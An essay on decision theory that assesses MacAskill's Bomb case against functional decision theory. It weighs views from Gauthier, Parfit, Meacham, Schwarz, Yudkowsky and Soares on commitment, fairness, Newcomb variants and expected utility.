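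Version B, which Gauthier adopted later, requires that we still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made our lives go better. An agent who sees the bomb knows that being a Left-taker has only put her in danger, so version B gives her no reason to take Left. The hitchhiker in the city knows that her disposition saved her life, so version B supports paying the driver. These verdicts are close to the combination many people want. Version B also resembles the earlier principle of acting on a costly disposition only if one has benefited from it overall.

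Parfit objects that version B can give too much weight to past benefits. Suppose that ignoring threats once saved your life on the island. A rescue party has now landed, and you will soon be free if you give up the coconut. Version B still implies that it is rational to refuse and be blown up, because your disposition has done you more good than harm over your life as a whole. Similarly, in Bomb, if a general disposition to follow the best policy once got the agent out of the desert, version B supports acting on it now and burning to death. Parfit thinks the idea of being true to a commitment has some appeal for promises but makes little sense for threats.

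Version C avoids this by requiring that the disposition benefit us at the time we act on it. An agent looking at the bomb would be better off without her disposition, so version C doesn't support taking Left. But it doesn't support paying the driver either, because once the hitchhiker is in the city, she would be better off losing her disposition just long enough to keep the money. Gauthier's main conclusion is that keeping such promises is rational, and he would have to give it up if he accepted version C.

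Gauthier gave a more direct argument for premise 2 in his writing on nuclear deterrence. Suppose a country can prevent an attack by intending to retaliate. David Lewis thought that it could be rational to form this intention but irrational to retaliate if the attack came. Gauthier replied that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Parfit answered that the policy's success requires only the intention or disposition, and that the acts are unwelcome side effects.

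This fits Bomb well, because a Left-taker's policy succeeds when she finds Left empty, and then she doesn't burn. Her defenders can reply that the prediction was about whether she would take Left on seeing a bomb, and now that she sees one, she must take Left for it to be true that she would. That is correct, but being someone who would take Left no longer benefits her. Parfit responded "So what?" to Gauthier's claim that someone whose deterrent had failed had a reason to carry out her threat because her policy's expected value had depended on her willingness to do so.

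According to Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, a resolute agent carries out a plan she has adopted, even if she would choose differently were she deciding afresh. Meacham (2010) points out in *Binding and Its Consequences* that McClennen's and Gauthier's proposals both require an earlier plan or commitment. If the agent in Bomb resolved to take Left before the predictor studied her, resolute choice supports taking it. MacAskill doesn't mention any such plan, so resolute choice gives his agent no reason to take Left.

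Meacham's own alternative, cohesive decision theory, doesn't need an earlier plan. He defines a comprehensive strategy as a function that assigns an act to every decision problem an agent might face, and gives each strategy CS the value

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(wᵢ : CS) · iu(wᵢ)

Here wᵢ ranges over the ways the world might be, and ic and iu are the agent's initial credences and utilities. ic(wᵢ : CS) is her initial credence in wᵢ on the supposition that she follows the strategy. She should do whatever the best strategy prescribes for the problem she faces. In effect, she does what she would have bound herself to do if she could have, whether or not she ever thought about it.

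The supposition can be evidential or causal, and this matters in Bomb. On the evidential version, supposing that the agent is a Left-taker makes it nearly certain that Left is empty, so she should take Left. On the causal version, the answer depends on whether her strategy could have influenced the predictor. It could have if he studied her as an adult, and then she should take Left. But if he made his prediction before she was born, her strategy couldn't have influenced it, so she should take Right. MacAskill says only that the predictor is long dead, which leaves both possibilities open.

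| View | If she settled on Left before the prediction | If she never made a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Global CDT | Take Right | Take Right |
| Gauthier, version A | Take Left | No support for Left |
| Gauthier, version B | No support for Left, unless the disposition has already brought greater benefits | No support for Left |
| Gauthier, version C | No support for Left | No support for Left |
| Resolute choice | Take Left | No support for Left |
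| Cohesive, evidential | Take Left | Take Left |
| Cohesive, causal | Take Left | Take Left only if her strategy could have influenced the predictor |

One might object that it isn't reasonable for an agent to act on credences she no longer has. Meacham replies that this objection is hard to state without begging the question. If "reasonable" means what standard decision theory recommends, the critic has assumed that cohesive decision theory is wrong. An agent who follows the best strategy also takes account of what she has learned, because the strategy can prescribe different acts for different evidence. Meacham thinks we are justified in accepting his theory to the extent that it gives intuitively correct answers. That standard is fair, but it makes Bomb a problem for him, because taking Left seems intuitively wrong to most people. He grants that theories like his have counterintuitive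 consequences of their own, such as taking only one box when both are transparent.

### Would she choose to stay that way?

Another argument for policy-level theories is that they are stable. The philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out in 1982 that choosing a decision rule is itself a decision problem, and that a rule may recommend adopting a different one. Meacham calls a rule self-recommending if, by its own standard, the strategy of someone who follows it is among the best.

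CDT fails this test in the Satan's Apple puzzle. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. No single piece makes the difference between taking finitely many and infinitely many, so a CDT agent takes each one and ends with −9. She would have done better by following a rule to stop after a hundred pieces.

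Bomb also gives CDT and EDT agents a reason to want to become UDT agents. If a pill could make the change, they would pay just under $100 for it before the predictor studied them. A UDT agent wouldn't take a pill that turned her into a CDT agent, even with the bomb in front of her, because someone who would take that pill on seeing a bomb is disposed to take Right. Her defenders can see this refusal as integrity, while her critics can object that she is turning down a way to save her life.

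Meacham regards a theory's failure to recommend itself as a reason to look for another, though not in every case. A rule may reasonably advise an agent against following it in future if she expects to forget something, acquire different values or lack the will to comply. An alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of a bar might do best to go there and not drink. By Meacham's rule she should go, even though she believes she will probably drink.

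The argument that a reason to become a UDT agent justifies what the agent later does is similar to one Parfit considers about promises. If other people could tell what we intended, the self-interest theory might imply that we should make ourselves believe it is rational to keep promises even when doing so is worse for us. Some people conclude that keeping such promises is rational. Parfit objects that if the self-interest theory is true, this belief is false, because the two are incompatible, and if the theory is false, its support for the belief is no evidence that the belief is true. In his 2001 paper he credits the objection to the philosopher Shelly Kagan.

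The same objection applies to CDT agents who would take the pill. If CDT is true, taking Left on seeing the bomb is irrational, whatever kind of agent they would have liked to become, and if CDT is false, what they would choose by its standard doesn't matter. Gauthier himself imagined a demon who rewards false beliefs about rationality. Parfit supposes that the demon rewards people for believing that one must be called Bertie and wear a pink bow tie to act rationally. A CDT agent would have a reason to acquire that belief too, even though it is false.

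A defender of UDT can avoid this objection by treating stability as a requirement on any good theory, without relying on CDT's advice. But a bad theory can be stable. A theory that says always to take the left-hand box, and ranks strategies by how often they lead to that box, recommends itself. So stability could at most count against CDT and EDT, and only if a rational agent must always approve in advance of the choices she will make later. Someone who thinks new information can change which standard of success is relevant has no reason to accept that requirement.

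### Binding herself in advance

Nearly everyone would bind themselves to take Left if they could do it before the predictor studied them. Meacham distinguishes two senses of binding yourself. In the first, you perform an extra act that leads directly to the outcome of a plan, such as setting a machine to open the box for you. In the second, you have the willpower to carry out whatever you planned.

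If the agent has set a machine to take Left for her, she has no choice to make when she sees the bomb. Her death is terrible luck, but she does nothing irrational at that point. If she has only her willpower, she can still take Right, so the original question of what she should do remains.

The timing is important as well:

| When she could bind herself | CDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the predictor studies her | Binds herself to Left | Binds herself to Left |
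| After the prediction, before she looks | Does not bind herself | Binds herself to Left |
| After she sees the bomb | Does not bind herself | Does not bind herself |

CDT and EDT differ in the second row. Once the predictor has filled the boxes, the agent can't remove a bomb by binding herself to Left. If a CDT agent thinks there is a bomb with probability p, binding herself to Left has an expected loss of pD, whereas staying free to take Right has an expected loss of only $100 × p. An EDT agent binds herself because she treats doing so as excellent evidence that Left is empty. Meacham describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor acts before the agent is born, so even a CDT agent who can bind herself never has a chance to influence him. Similarly, if MacAskill's predictor died before the agent was born, a CDT agent would never have bound herself to Left.

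The agent in Bomb hasn't bound herself to anything. Does it matter that she would have? In their 2004 discussion of Satan's Apple, the philosophers Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne defended standard decision theory by saying that Eve gets into trouble only because she can't bind herself. A defender of CDT could excuse a Right-taker's nearly certain loss of $100 in the same way. Meacham replies that adding options creates a different problem, so Eve's success there would not excuse standard decision theory's failure in the original. It might if every theory led to disaster without binding, but cohesive decision theory doesn't.

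Meacham's point also counts against a quick argument for Left. If a problem in which she can bind herself is different from Bomb, then what she would do there doesn't by itself settle what she should do in Bomb. Cohesive decision theory connects the two problems, but its critics reject that connection.

### Commitment theory

The July 2026 post that introduced Bomb\* gives up the claim that taking Left is rational, in an attempt to end the argument. According to the post, LessWrong's theorists have been doing "commitment theory", which studies how people should bind their future selves to act irrationally. The theory begins with a "great commitment", a resolution made now to do whatever it would have been good to precommit to. Someone who has made this commitment pays the driver, refuses the blackmailer and takes Left out of loyalty to her past self.

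In the post's version of Bomb\*, she panics and reaches for the glitter bomb but can't bring herself to take it. She would hate herself for betraying the commitment, so she takes Left and burns. The author considers it an empirical question whether a real person could do this. The author offers this account to make the behavior easier to understand, but thinks LessWrong's usual view is closer to the truth.

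This view does remove part of the disagreement, because nobody has to say that burning is rational or that the agent can change what is already in the box. MacAskill could accept most of the view, since he also thinks it can be good to become someone who will act irrationally.

But commitment theory doesn't always recommend the same act as UDT. Suppose an agent who has never made the great commitment sees a bomb in Left. She should still take Left according to UDT. Under commitment theory, she has no earlier resolution to honor, and making one now would only kill her, so she may take Right. MacAskill's agent seems to be in this position.

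The timing problem also applies here, because a CDT agent has a reason to make the commitment today only if it can affect predictions that nobody has made yet. The post responds that almost nobody has been predicting people accurately enough for older predictions to matter. That is reasonable in ordinary life, but it doesn't apply to Bomb\*, where the predictor is long dead and almost never wrong.

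If an agent who made the commitment in good time wants to be loyal to her past self more than she wants to avoid burning, she is like Schwarz's agents with altered preferences. Taking Left is then rational for her even according to CDT, and she doesn't need commitment theory. If she would rather break the commitment and live, she faces a new form of the original question, which is why loyalty should outweigh her life.

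Keeping a commitment to her past self isn't much like keeping a promise to the driver. The driver would lose $1,000 if the hitchhiker cheated him, but her past self loses nothing if she takes Right. People can also release each other from promises, and she is the only person who could hold her to this one. A defender might reply that a commitment she could cancel on seeing a bomb would have been useless. That is true, but it only shows that she had a reason to be someone who would take Left, which the critics already accept.

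## Whether the verdict refutes the theories that give it

MacAskill uses Bomb as a counterexample to FDT, which implies that the agent should take Left. He judges that she shouldn't, and if he is right, FDT is false. But someone more confident in FDT than in that judgement can instead conclude that the judgement is wrong.

The judgement that the agent should take Right deserves less weight the more likely people are to make it by mistake. Suppose a reader is 80% confident in FDT before she hears about Bomb, and every rival she takes seriously recommends Right. On hearing the case, she feels strongly that the agent should take Right. Suppose also that she had a 95% chance of reacting this way if one of the rivals is correct. If her chance of reacting this way was only 10% given that FDT is correct, her confidence in FDT should fall to about 30%. But if a horror of burning raised that chance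 to 70%, her confidence should fall only to about 75%.

A supporter of FDT can reply to MacAskill by adding to the case for the theory, or by showing that people would favor Right even if it were the wrong choice. Most of the debate has been about the first reply.

### Who gets the most utility?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT mainly from its performance. FDT agents get more utility than CDT agents in Newcomb's problem, more than EDT agents in the smoking lesion problem, and more than both in Parfit's hitchhiker. If a theory should be judged over many problems, one strange verdict may not count much against it.

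In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill agrees with the spirit of this test but objects that Yudkowsky and Soares keep changing what they measure. Sometimes they mean utility over a lifetime, sometimes average utility if an agent faced one problem repeatedly, and sometimes expected utility, without saying when to calculate it. A critic can also measure how well the agent does in the situation she actually faces. The table applies each measure to Bomb and to Parfit's hitchhiker.

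| Measure | Who does best in Bomb | Who does best in Parfit's hitchhiker |
|---|---|---|
| Utility over a lifetime, if nothing else in it depends on her theory | FDT agents, on average | FDT agents, on average |
| Average over repetitions, with a new prediction each time | FDT agents | FDT agents |
| Expected utility before the prediction | FDT agents | FDT agents |
| Expected utility once she sees the bomb or reaches the city | CDT and EDT agents | CDT and EDT agents |
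| Utility in the situation actually faced | CDT and EDT agents, who pay $100 and live | CDT and EDT agents, who keep $1,000 if they reach the city |

Each way of measuring success favors the same theory in Bomb and in the hitchhiker case, which weakens the appeal to performance as a reply to Bomb. People who measure success in advance already think FDT does well in Bomb, so they have no bad result for the hitchhiker case to outweigh. If they instead measure it after the agent has seen the bomb, they will also think FDT does badly when the hitchhiker pays in the city. The hitchhiker case helps FDT only with people who independently feel that she should pay.

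The lifetime measure is also less favorable to FDT than the table suggests, because it depends on what else happens in the agent's life. Yudkowsky and Soares say that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT. MacAskill replies that it depends on the world she lives in. If people burned FDT's followers at the stake, he would hope she followed any other theory. If she might carry a gene for cancer, he would hope she followed EDT. A commenter objected to the second example because no decision theory can change whether the daughter was born with the gene. The commenter is right if the parent wants a theory that will benefit her, since hearing that she followed EDT could at most be good news about her genes.

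MacAskill adds that none of these theories would be the best procedure for a real person to follow, because nobody has time to calculate the expected utility of everything they do. Demski answers that we can evaluate a single output, such as "Left" on seeing a bomb, without asking whether anyone could follow FDT all the time. That avoids the problem of computing power, but Left is still the better output only if he evaluates it in advance.

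Schwarz proposes a different test, which is to take a wide range of decision problems, ignore how the agents came to face them, and see which theory gets better results. He thinks selfish CDT agents generally win on that test, although he grants that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. He admits that he can't prove his test is more suitable. A reader compared thought experiments to the small automatic tests programmers run on their code, and claimed that only FDT passes them all. Schwarz replied that somebody has to decide what counts as passing, and that in his view FDT fails every case in his post.

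### Fair problems

No decision theory does best in every problem that someone could invent. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with "alphabetical decision theory", the rule of picking whichever act comes first in the alphabet. It is a terrible rule, but its followers would get rich if a predictor rewarded them and punished everyone else. They accept that someone could design a problem to ruin FDT agents in the same way, so they limit their claim to fair problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in the problem itself. They know of no fair problem in which FDT agents do worse than agents who follow a rival theory.

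Bomb seems fair by this definition. The predictor responds only to what the agent would do on seeing a bomb, regardless of which theory leads her to do it, so FDT's supporters can't dismiss the case as unfair.

The definition is only informal, though, and Yudkowsky and Soares give a problem case in a footnote. In it, somebody keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses, while followers of other theories may win. The punisher looks only at what people do, yet the game is plainly unfair to the FDT agent. It would be fairer to compare the FDT agent's result with that of a CDT agent in a game built around a copy of the CDT agent. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how to convert problems like this in general.

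Demski thought that one-player games could solve the difficulty. A game tree includes the player's strategy and some chance events but not her decision theory, so it can't represent an unfair problem. UDT gets the highest prior expected utility in every such game. This makes the claim precise but also nearly true by definition, because UDT simply tells the player to pick the strategy with the highest prior expected utility.

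Schwarz objects to the words "depends only on". If they refer to what the agent's behavior is evidence for, EDT will often do better than FDT. A defender of CDT will say that even Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the agent's winnings depend on what is already in the opaque box, which she can't control. Schwarz sees a reading on which FDT agents do better in many fair problems, but he considers it tailored to FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Newcomb's predictor punishes two-boxers, and that anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box. That is true of someone the predictor hasn't studied yet. CDT and FDT disagree about whether it is still true of someone standing in front of the boxes, so the notion of fairness can't settle their disagreement.

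### Newcomb's Revenge

Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* describes a case that rewards two-boxers. The agent has the same boxes and options as in Newcomb's problem, but a demon has tried to predict what she would do in the original problem. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the demon concluded that she would take both boxes there, and nothing if it concluded that she would take only one.

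In Newcomb's Revenge everyone takes both boxes, including FDT agents. People who would take two boxes in the original problem leave with $1,001,000, and people who would take one leave with $1,000. Schwarz sees no reason to think this demon is more far-fetched or less fair than Newcomb's predictor.

Which disposition earns more therefore depends on which problem the agent is more likely to meet. Suppose she will face only one of them, that it will be Newcomb's problem with probability p, and that neither predictor makes mistakes. A one-boxer expects $1,000,000p + $1,000(1 − p), and a two-boxer expects $1,000p + $1,001,000(1 − p). One-boxing earns more if p is above about 0.50025.

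A commenter on Schwarz's post argued that predictors who reward trustworthiness are far more common than demons who punish it. People constantly judge each other's character when deciding whom to trust, and the trustworthy benefit. Schwarz answered that real people also care about each other, their integrity and their reputations, so these dealings may not be Newcomb's problems. The commenter seems right about how common each kind of predictor is. But if Schwarz is right about what people care about, a CDT agent who cares about the same things will get most of the same rewards.

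*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a July 2026 reply to Bentham's Bulldog, tries to exclude Newcomb's Revenge on principle. It limits the comparison to problems in which the agent knows everything about the set-up, including which simulations of her might be running, and in which predictors can simulate her acts but can't directly read which theory she follows. If the demon simulates an FDT agent facing Newcomb's problem, and the simulated agent knows that she may be in the demon's simulation, she takes both boxes and the real agent gets $1,001,000. FDT agents lose only if the demon convinces the simulated agent that she is in the ordinary problem.

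The reply then argues that deception could help any theory. In a case it calls Newcomb's Apology, the demon fills the box if the agent would take one box in Newcomb's problem. FDT agents get $1,001,000 and CDT agents get $1,000. If Revenge and Apology are equally likely, they cancel out, and the comparison between the theories depends on the problems without deception.

One reader asked how the simulated agent could know that her answer to Newcomb's problem might be used in a different one. The reply's author said that FDT's answer changes if that is possible. For example, a small Newcomb's problem might have prizes of $1 and $1,000, while a version of Revenge with prizes of $1 million and $1 billion depends on what she does in the small one. An agent who might be in either should take both boxes in the small problem, because a billion dollars may be at stake. This is sensible, but it means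 FDT has an answer to Newcomb's problem only once we know which other problems that answer might be used in.

The argument from symmetry also depends on Revenge and Apology being equally likely, and two cases can be described symmetrically without being equally likely. Still, Schwarz gives no reason to expect Revenge more often than Apology. His case refutes the claim that FDT agents do better whatever the world is like, a claim Yudkowsky and Soares had already given up.

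### Do critics demand too much?

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* argues that critics hold FDT to a standard they would never apply to anything else. The paper accepts that torture is wrong, even though one can imagine a world where everyone else's mind belongs to a five-dimensional being that secretly enjoys it. Nobody gives up the rule against torture because of that imagined world. We mostly judge rules by how they work when people understand their situation, and the paper asks critics to judge decision theories the same way.

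This reply is a good answer to someone who rejects FDT because governments might torture its followers, but it is much less useful against Bomb, where the agent understands her situation perfectly and nobody deceives her. Bomb breaks only one of the reply's conditions, that predictors simulate perfectly. If FDT's supporters exclude Bomb for that reason, they must also exclude Yudkowsky and Soares's version of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor is right only 99% of the time.

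The complaint about contrived cases also applies to both sides, since FDT's supporters use perfect twins and mind-reading drivers against CDT. The reply does offer everyday examples that support FDT, such as an employer who hires only people she thinks won't slack off. But a commenter pointed out that a human who judges faces isn't running the other person's algorithm, so FDT may not tell a hitchhiker to pay a human driver. If so, FDT gets less support from ordinary life than it first appears to.

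### Procreation

In Schwarz's other case, which involves no demon, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. He would rather live miserably than never have existed.

Suppose a childless life is worth 10 to him, a life with children 4, and never existing 0. Let r be the probability that his father would have made the same choice as he does. If FDT's output were "no children", he would exist with probability 1 − r, so this output is worth 10(1 − r), while "children" is worth 4. An FDT agent therefore has children if r is above 0.6. A CDT agent notes that he has already been born, stays childless, and has a much better life.

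Several of Schwarz's readers thought the case was incoherent. If the father faced exactly the same choice, he must have worried about his own father too, and so on back through the family. The first man in the line would have had no such worry and would have stayed childless. Schwarz replied that he had said only that the son has reason to believe his father faced the same choice. That belief can be false and still produce the recommendation, but the case is then not a fair problem, because fair problems require accurate beliefs.

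Another reader thought the comparison was unfair because only the FDT agent's existence depends on his theory. CDT agents of this kind would indeed rarely be born if every son shared his father's theory, but sons needn't do so. A CDT agent with an FDT father exists and is happy, which is the best result available.

Procreation is therefore more troubling for FDT than Newcomb's Revenge. In most cases where FDT agents make a choice that leaves them worse off, being disposed to make that choice made them better off in expectation. In Procreation, the son benefited from his father's choice, but his own choice leaves him with children he doesn't want. Schwarz sees no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in such a situation. A supporter could reply that the father's reasoning was too different from the son's for FDT to link them, but FDT has no settled way of deciding whether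 it was.

### A $1,000 fine

Even if FDT had done better in all these comparisons, we would still need to explain why people judge that the agent should take Right. They may do so only because burning to death is so horrible, or because they can't take a probability of 10⁻²⁴ seriously. To test this, a commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less accurate.

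Suppose the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, and he attaches a $1,000 fine to Left if he predicts that the agent would take Right on seeing a fine there. Taking Right still costs $100. An agent who would take Left despite the fine faces it 1% of the time, so her expected cost is 0.01 × $1,000 = $10. An agent who would take Right to avoid the fine faces it 99% of the time and pays $100 each time, so her expected cost is 0.99 × $100 = $99.

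The agent now sees that taking Left carries a $1,000 fine, while taking Right costs $100. She faces no further predictions and has no reputation to protect. Her situation is plausible, since a predictor who is right 99% of the time makes mistakes fairly often.

Right still seems to be the better choice, since Left costs her $900 more and gets her nothing. But taking Left no longer seems insane. It seems more like stubbornness, or an expensive way of being consistent. The judgement that she should take Right doesn't depend on fire or on tiny probabilities, but much of its force in the original case comes from the stakes.

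If we shrink the fine further, to $101, a Left-taker's expected cost is $1.01 and a Right-taker's is still $99. An agent who sees the fine would save only a dollar by taking Right, and many people may not mind if she sticks to her policy and takes Left. A critic of FDT can say that small mistakes seem less serious than large ones, while a supporter can say that people were reacting to the size of the loss, not to a principle about certain outcomes. The example fits both explanations. But because Guaranteed Payoffs applies as strictly to one dollar as to a life, the example suggests that people who are sure about the bomb needn't be equally sure about that principle.

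Some people don't share the judgement even in the original case. One commenter on MacAskill's post said his intuition was to take the box with the bomb, and doubted that avoiding it was the obvious or universal answer.

Storytelling can also make FDT more appealing. A reader of Schwarz's post suspected that people like one-boxing because it resembles tales in which modest people do better than greedy ones. With Schwarz's help, he constructed a duller example. Alice pays Fred $20 for walking her dog. Later she asks for $9 back, and convinces him that she would have paid only $10 if she hadn't worked out that FDT would tell him to return the $9. An FDT agent returns it, because he ends up with $11 instead of the $10 he would have received if he were disposed to refuse. But Fred has earned the $20 and already has it, and most people would probably tell him to keep it. If we discount the horror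 in Bomb, we should also discount the gratitude and good morals in the stories that make FDT attractive.

### The rivals' own bad verdicts

If every theory gives an implausible verdict somewhere, one such verdict can't be enough to reject FDT. The usual example against CDT is a prisoner's dilemma with an exact psychological twin. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each twin gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A CDT agent and her twin both defect, for the same reason as Twinky and her clone, so each gets $1,000.

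EDT gives an embarrassing verdict in the smoking lesion problem. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, avoiding fatal cancer is worth $1,000,000, and the risk of cancer is 99% with the lesion and 1% without it. An EDT agent abstains from smoking, which gives up $1,000 without changing her risk.

Many people would like to cooperate with the twin, smoke, and take Right in Bomb. Each of the three theories, in its usual form, recommends only two of those choices.

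| | Cooperate with the twin | Smoke | Take Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | No | Yes | Yes |
| EDT | Yes | No | Yes |
| FDT | Yes | Yes | No |

MacAskill thinks FDT's error is by far the worst. He has a good case if we judge the errors at the moment of choice, because the agent in Bomb knows that Left will kill her and Right won't. The CDT agent doesn't know what her twin will do, and the EDT agent doesn't know whether she has the lesion. But a CDT agent loses out every time she plays her twin, while an agent who takes Left burns to death only once in a trillion trillion predictions. Someone who cares about average results will therefore rank CDT's error as worse than FDT's.

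The comparison also won't persuade people who don't think their own theory gives wrong verdicts. Schwarz says he knows of no case in which CDT, properly spelled out, gives a problematic verdict. He suspects that Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, would say the same about EDT, and he notes that Ahmed and Huw Price have argued that cases like the smoking lesion would have to be highly unusual. FDT's supporters likewise defend their theory's verdict in Bomb when they say that Left is correct. Even readers who do see faults in CDT and EDT might conclude that all three theories are wrong.

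Such a reader could try to keep the two FDT answers she likes and drop the third. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* separates two questions: what would change if the agent decided differently, and whether she should evaluate her options in advance. An agent could accept FDT's answer to the first question and still rule out whatever she can see is false. She would cooperate with her twin, because she hasn't seen what the twin does. She would smoke, because the lesion doesn't model her reasoning. She would take Right, because she can see the bomb.

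So Bomb is evidence against judging choices by prior expected utility, but not against subjunctive dependence. However, an agent who follows the compromise would take both boxes when she can see that both are full. She would also refuse to pay the driver the $1,000 after reaching the city, so the compromise loses FDT's answer in the case that many people find the most persuasive reason to accept FDT.

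### What the experts think

The academic neglect of FDT that prompted MacAskill's critique is some evidence against the theory, because outsiders usually have reason to defer to specialists who agree. The strength of that evidence depends on what the specialists have agreed on.

Some specialists follow CDT and others EDT, but both theories recommend Right in Bomb, so specialists who accept either would be expected to reject Left. Their agreement about Bomb comes partly from theories they already hold, which makes it weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be. LessWrong's readers have learned to think about these problems from one another, so their agreement is weak evidence too.

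The rejection of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper is little evidence about Bomb, which MacAskill hadn't yet published. Schwarz wrote that finding a theory unconvincing is no reason to reject a paper, and that he rarely finds published arguments convincing. As a referee, he complained mainly about unclear claims, missing literature and weak arguments against CDT and EDT. His expertise matters a lot on those points, but less on whether to burn rather than pay $100, because no theorem or body of evidence settles that question and a philosopher has to rely on much the same judgements as anyone else.

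Academic opinion is also more varied than the number of FDT's followers suggests. Schwarz lists related proposals by Justin Fisher and Christopher Meacham, and says that Wolfgang Spohn favors committing ourselves to one-boxing before we face Newcomb's problem. He also reports that many one-boxers in one of his undergraduate classes agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning applied even when both boxes are transparent. Students can be wrong, and those who go on to study decision theory may learn why. But people who keep that view may also lose interest in a field that treats it as a mistake.

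### One question or two

Some of the disagreement may arise because some people are asking which act is rational in a given situation, while others are asking which kind of agent it would be best to build or become. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* thinks that CDT answers the first question and FDT the second, and that Newcomb's problem looks paradoxical because a rational algorithm can produce an irrational act. Another reader was baffled that people say they don't want to die in the desert, then call the algorithm that would leave them there the better one. The first commenter replied by asking whether the outcome in question is that of a single decision or of a general way of deciding.

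In Bomb, the questions of which box it is rational to take and which agent to build seem to have different answers, since FDT's critics can agree that a designer who expects the predictor should build an agent that takes Left. MacAskill says that what we should code into an AI will be messier than CDT, EDT or FDT and will depend on the world and the AI's computing power. Dai's worry about selfish values applies to humans and not to AIs.

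Bomb wouldn't refute FDT if FDT were only a theory about which agents to build, but Yudkowsky and Soares present it as a principle for choosing acts and as a rival to CDT and EDT. Demski also rejects separating the question of which agents to build from the question of which acts to choose. He thinks the best procedures should follow the best policies, and the best policies should consist of the best acts. On that view, if it is right to build an agent who takes Left, it is right for her to take Left.

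FDT's supporters are committed to an answer about the woman who is looking at the bomb, and her case counts against them, though it doesn't prove them wrong. The judgement that she should pay to take Right still holds when we replace the bomb with a fine. FDT's better average results can't cancel that judgement, because the averages include situations she knows she isn't in. Someone who finds it obvious that the hitchhiker should pay, because of the policy and not because of what she owes the driver, may reasonably trust that judgement more and accept Left. There is much less reason to accept Left if paying the driver seems right only as a matter of decency.
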